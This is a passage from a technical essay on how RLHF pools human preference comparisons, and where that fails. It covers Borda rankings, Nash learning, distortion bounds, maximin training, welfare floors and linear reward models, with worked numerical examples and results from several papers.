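Because the Borda rule violates independence, the ranking of a and b also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains four paraphrases of a, and people split evenly between them. Each paraphrase wins 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and b wins 52 per cent, so a now ranks above b although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many such near-copies. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. That would rank b above a again, but somebody has to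 decide how to measure similarity.

### Two populations with the same comparisons

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Nobody's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | a, b, c | c, b, a | b |
| Second population | b, a, c | c, a, b | a |

In each population the two halves have opposite rankings, so every pairwise share and every Borda score is one half, and the fitted reward is the same for all three responses. Someone who wants to avoid giving anybody their last choice should pick b in the first population and a in the second. No method that uses only pairwise shares can do this, because its input is identical in the two cases.

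The missing information is which answers came from the same person. If everyone compares a with b and then b with c, half of the first population will prefer a to b and b to c, but nobody in the second will. Asking people to pick the best of the three also distinguishes the two populations, since people choose a or c in the first and b or c in the second.

Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. They also report that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out which types of preference exist and how common they are. This is encouraging because an annotator who labels dozens of pairs has already supplied the information, and the developer only needs to keep it.

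Pooling also hides how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities as scores. Ninety per cent of people prefer y to z by 0.22 and choose it 56 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent prefer z by 10 and almost always choose it. The labels split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, but z is better by 0.8 on average. So pooled comparisons can fail to identify even the outcome with the highest total utility.

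### Getting more out of pooled comparisons

Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed *distributional* reward models, which give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. Suppose everyone ranks four responses in the same order, but half put a fifth response, q, first and half put it last. Then q wins half its comparisons against each of the other four. No single score can reproduce this, but a wide range of scores can. A cautious developer could then judge q by the bottom of its range.

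This would catch some disagreements that an ordinary reward hides. But it can't distinguish disagreement from guesswork, since q would get the same labels if everyone found it impossible to judge and tossed a coin. It also doesn't help with the two populations, because an even split on every pair fits a wide range for a and a narrow one for b, or the reverse.

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, and it does this without scoring responses. In the 60–40 example it always chooses a, which a majority prefers to each alternative. If a third of people rank the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a and the rest c, a, b, each response loses to another by two to one. Nash learning then gives each response a third of the time. In the two populations every policy ties with every other, so the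 method does not favor any of them.

Its main advantage is a better guarantee in the worst case. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared methods by their *distortion*, the highest average utility that any policy could reach divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and let η measure how reliably people choose the response they like more. When η is large:

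- choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward has a distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η²;
- Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no other method can guarantee less from one comparison per person.

If η is 20, the best guarantee is therefore only about a tenth of the possible utility. More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because someone who always picks the response they like more doesn't show whether they like it a little more or a lot more.

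### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, aims to protect the people whom a pooled reward serves worst. In *maximin training* of this kind, developers learn a separate reward for each group of annotators with similar preferences, then train the language model to maximize the lowest group's expected reward. Suppose both halves of each population value their first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 0. In the first population, option a gives the two halves (3, 0), option b gives (2, 2) and option c gives (0, 3), so maximin picks b. In the second population, it picks a.

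The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change which response maximin picks. If we add 5 to the rewards of the second half of the first population, the three responses give (3, 5), (2, 7) and (0, 8). Maximin now picks a, because the first half is worse off under every response and a gives it the most. Comparisons between responses don't supply the utility levels that maximin needs, so the developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

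### Limits on harm to individuals

Tossing a coin between the two responses provides one possible zero. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure everyone's welfare against it. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Let θ_n be the list of person n's weights. For a choice between two responses, let α be the first response's features minus the second's, and let s be the system's chance of choosing the first. Person n's gain over a coin toss is

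(α · θ_n)(s − ½),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Averaged over all the choices the system will face, this becomes θ_n · ψ, where ψ is the average of α(s − ½). They call ψ the system's *impact*. It contains everything about the system that affects anyone's welfare.

Harm is fairly easy to limit because each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries of ψ, and any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least approximately. Standard methods can therefore maximize total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor, θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n. The result is the same as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. If every floor is zero, nobody does worse on average than with coin tosses.

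Suppose a system faces two questions equally often, and Ann and Bob want opposite answers to both. The difference between the two answers is worth 10 to Ann on the first question and 3 on the second, and 1 and 2 to Bob. Each person gains half that amount when they get their answer and loses half when they don't. Total welfare is highest when the system always gives Ann's answer, so that Ann averages 3.25 and Bob averages −0.75. If neither person's average may fall below zero, the best the system can do is give Ann's answer to the first question and Bob's answer to the second three quarters of the time. Ann then averages 2.125 and Bob averages 0, so total welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.125. Bob still loses every time on the first question, because the floor applies only to his average.

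Unlike the total, a floor of zero doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Multiplying all of Bob's weights by 10 changes the total but not whether he is below zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how pooled training affects each person. They assume that training and deployment use the same mix of questions, and that the system answers in proportion to the preferences it predicts. Everyone's welfare is then the same as if the system copied a randomly chosen annotator on each question. The impact depends only on the share of labels for each answer. In both populations above, the impact is zero, so everyone does exactly as well as they would with coin tosses.

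If annotators always choose what they prefer and label equally often, pooled training is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen annotator decide each question. Each person then controls the same share of the decisions, which is close to the equal voice that Caiata and colleagues want. Pooling can therefore give people an equal say while losing most of the information about utility. In practice, developers usually train for high rewards instead of proportional answers, so one side decides the near ties and people no longer have equal shares.

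Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, where a charity should deliver food, whom a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine survey), and which response from a language model is better (the Community Alignment dataset).

| | Choices predicted correctly (per cent) | Average lead of the majority (percentage points) | Welfare lost if a random person decides (per cent) |
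|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8 | 66 | 15.7 |
| Community Alignment | 74.5 | 60 | 26.0 |
| Food distribution | 79.5 | 52 | 31.0 |
| Moral Machine | 60.1 | 41 | 41.8 |

The last column compares the total when a randomly chosen person decides with the highest possible total. The loss is larger where people disagree more, but it comes from the random choice, not from harm limits.

Community Alignment has the clearest results on harm. Some of its 2,387 annotators were worse off than they would have been with coin tosses under pooled training, under random choice, and even when the system maximized total welfare. Welfare floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose towards zero. Most of this fall came from accommodating a small number of people. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot the fall but don't state its size, so it is hard to judge whether the protection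 is worth it.

The floors also protect only the preferences that the researchers estimate. The first column shows how often each person's fitted weights predicted held-back choices. For the Moral Machine this was 60.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A floor built on such weights could easily leave someone below the level it is meant to guarantee. The kidney estimates are much better, although people answering the kidney questions contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of the repeated ones.

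### When the reward has to be linear

The Borda result assumes that each response can have its own score. A useful reward model also has to score responses nobody has compared, so its scores must depend on features that responses share. The simplest such reward is a weighted sum of these features.

Suppose responses a, b and c have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them c, b, a or a, b, c, depending on the sign of the weight, but it can never put b alone at the top, even if everyone prefers b. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a more general problem.

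Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. An unrestricted reward never does this, because it ranks responses by Borda score, which is higher for a response that everyone prefers. A linear reward has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, so it can reverse a unanimous preference if other comparisons are more common or involve larger differences in the features. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy found that rewards built from polynomials can fail in the same way.

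Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction, or *slack*, to each response's linear reward. With a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for b, the rewards for a, b and c are 0, 2.001 and 2, which gives the ranking b, c, a. They show how to find the smallest total correction that makes the reward match every unanimous preference and, unless the majority preferences form a cycle, every majority preference as well. If there is a cycle, they drop some of the majority preferences.

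New responses have no corrections, so a deployed model can use only the linear part. A second method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each required comparison it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of real preferences, this method violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12 per cent less often than a linear Bradley–Terry reward, but more than four fifths of the violations remained.

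Respecting majorities also changes the voting rule. In the 60–40 example, it ranks a above b, the reverse of the Borda ranking. In the two populations, it has no effect because no pair of options has a majority preference.

### Pooling compared with welfarism

Suppose people label each outcome according to how well off it makes them. With the values used for maximin, b has the utility vector (2, 2) in the first population and (3, 0) in the second, and a welfarist can treat these differently. The pooled shares are the same in both populations. Pooling therefore discards information that welfarism keeps about who prefers what and by how much.

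Keeping each person's comparisons separate restores their rankings and, with an agreed way of comparing people, their utilities. It doesn't restore the information that welfarism leaves out, so three separate rewards still leave X and Y tied.

To discover the envy in Y, one would have to ask whether persons 1 and 2 should swap bundles. Person 1 would say yes, person 2 would say no, and person 3 wouldn't mind. When pooled, these answers cancel out, as if nobody cared. If the answers are recorded with names, person 1's answer reveals her envy, but a welfarist rule still can't use it to rank X and Y.

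Information about people's needs can be lost even when each comparison is labelled with the name of the person who made it. One user may prefer short answers because a brain injury makes long ones hard to follow, and another because he finds reading dull. If they choose the same responses, they get the same reward function. Comparisons of finished responses also don't record whether the people affected had a say in them.

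However, pooled comparisons can contain information that utilities leave out. Annotators often judge outcomes that don't affect them, as the students did when they divided goods between imaginary people. Suppose six in ten annotators prefer X to Y because of the envy in Y, and the rest choose at random. X then wins 80 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, although no welfarist ranking of the three people's utilities could place it above Y. But the reward would be the same whether or not the annotators included person 1, the only one with anything to envy.
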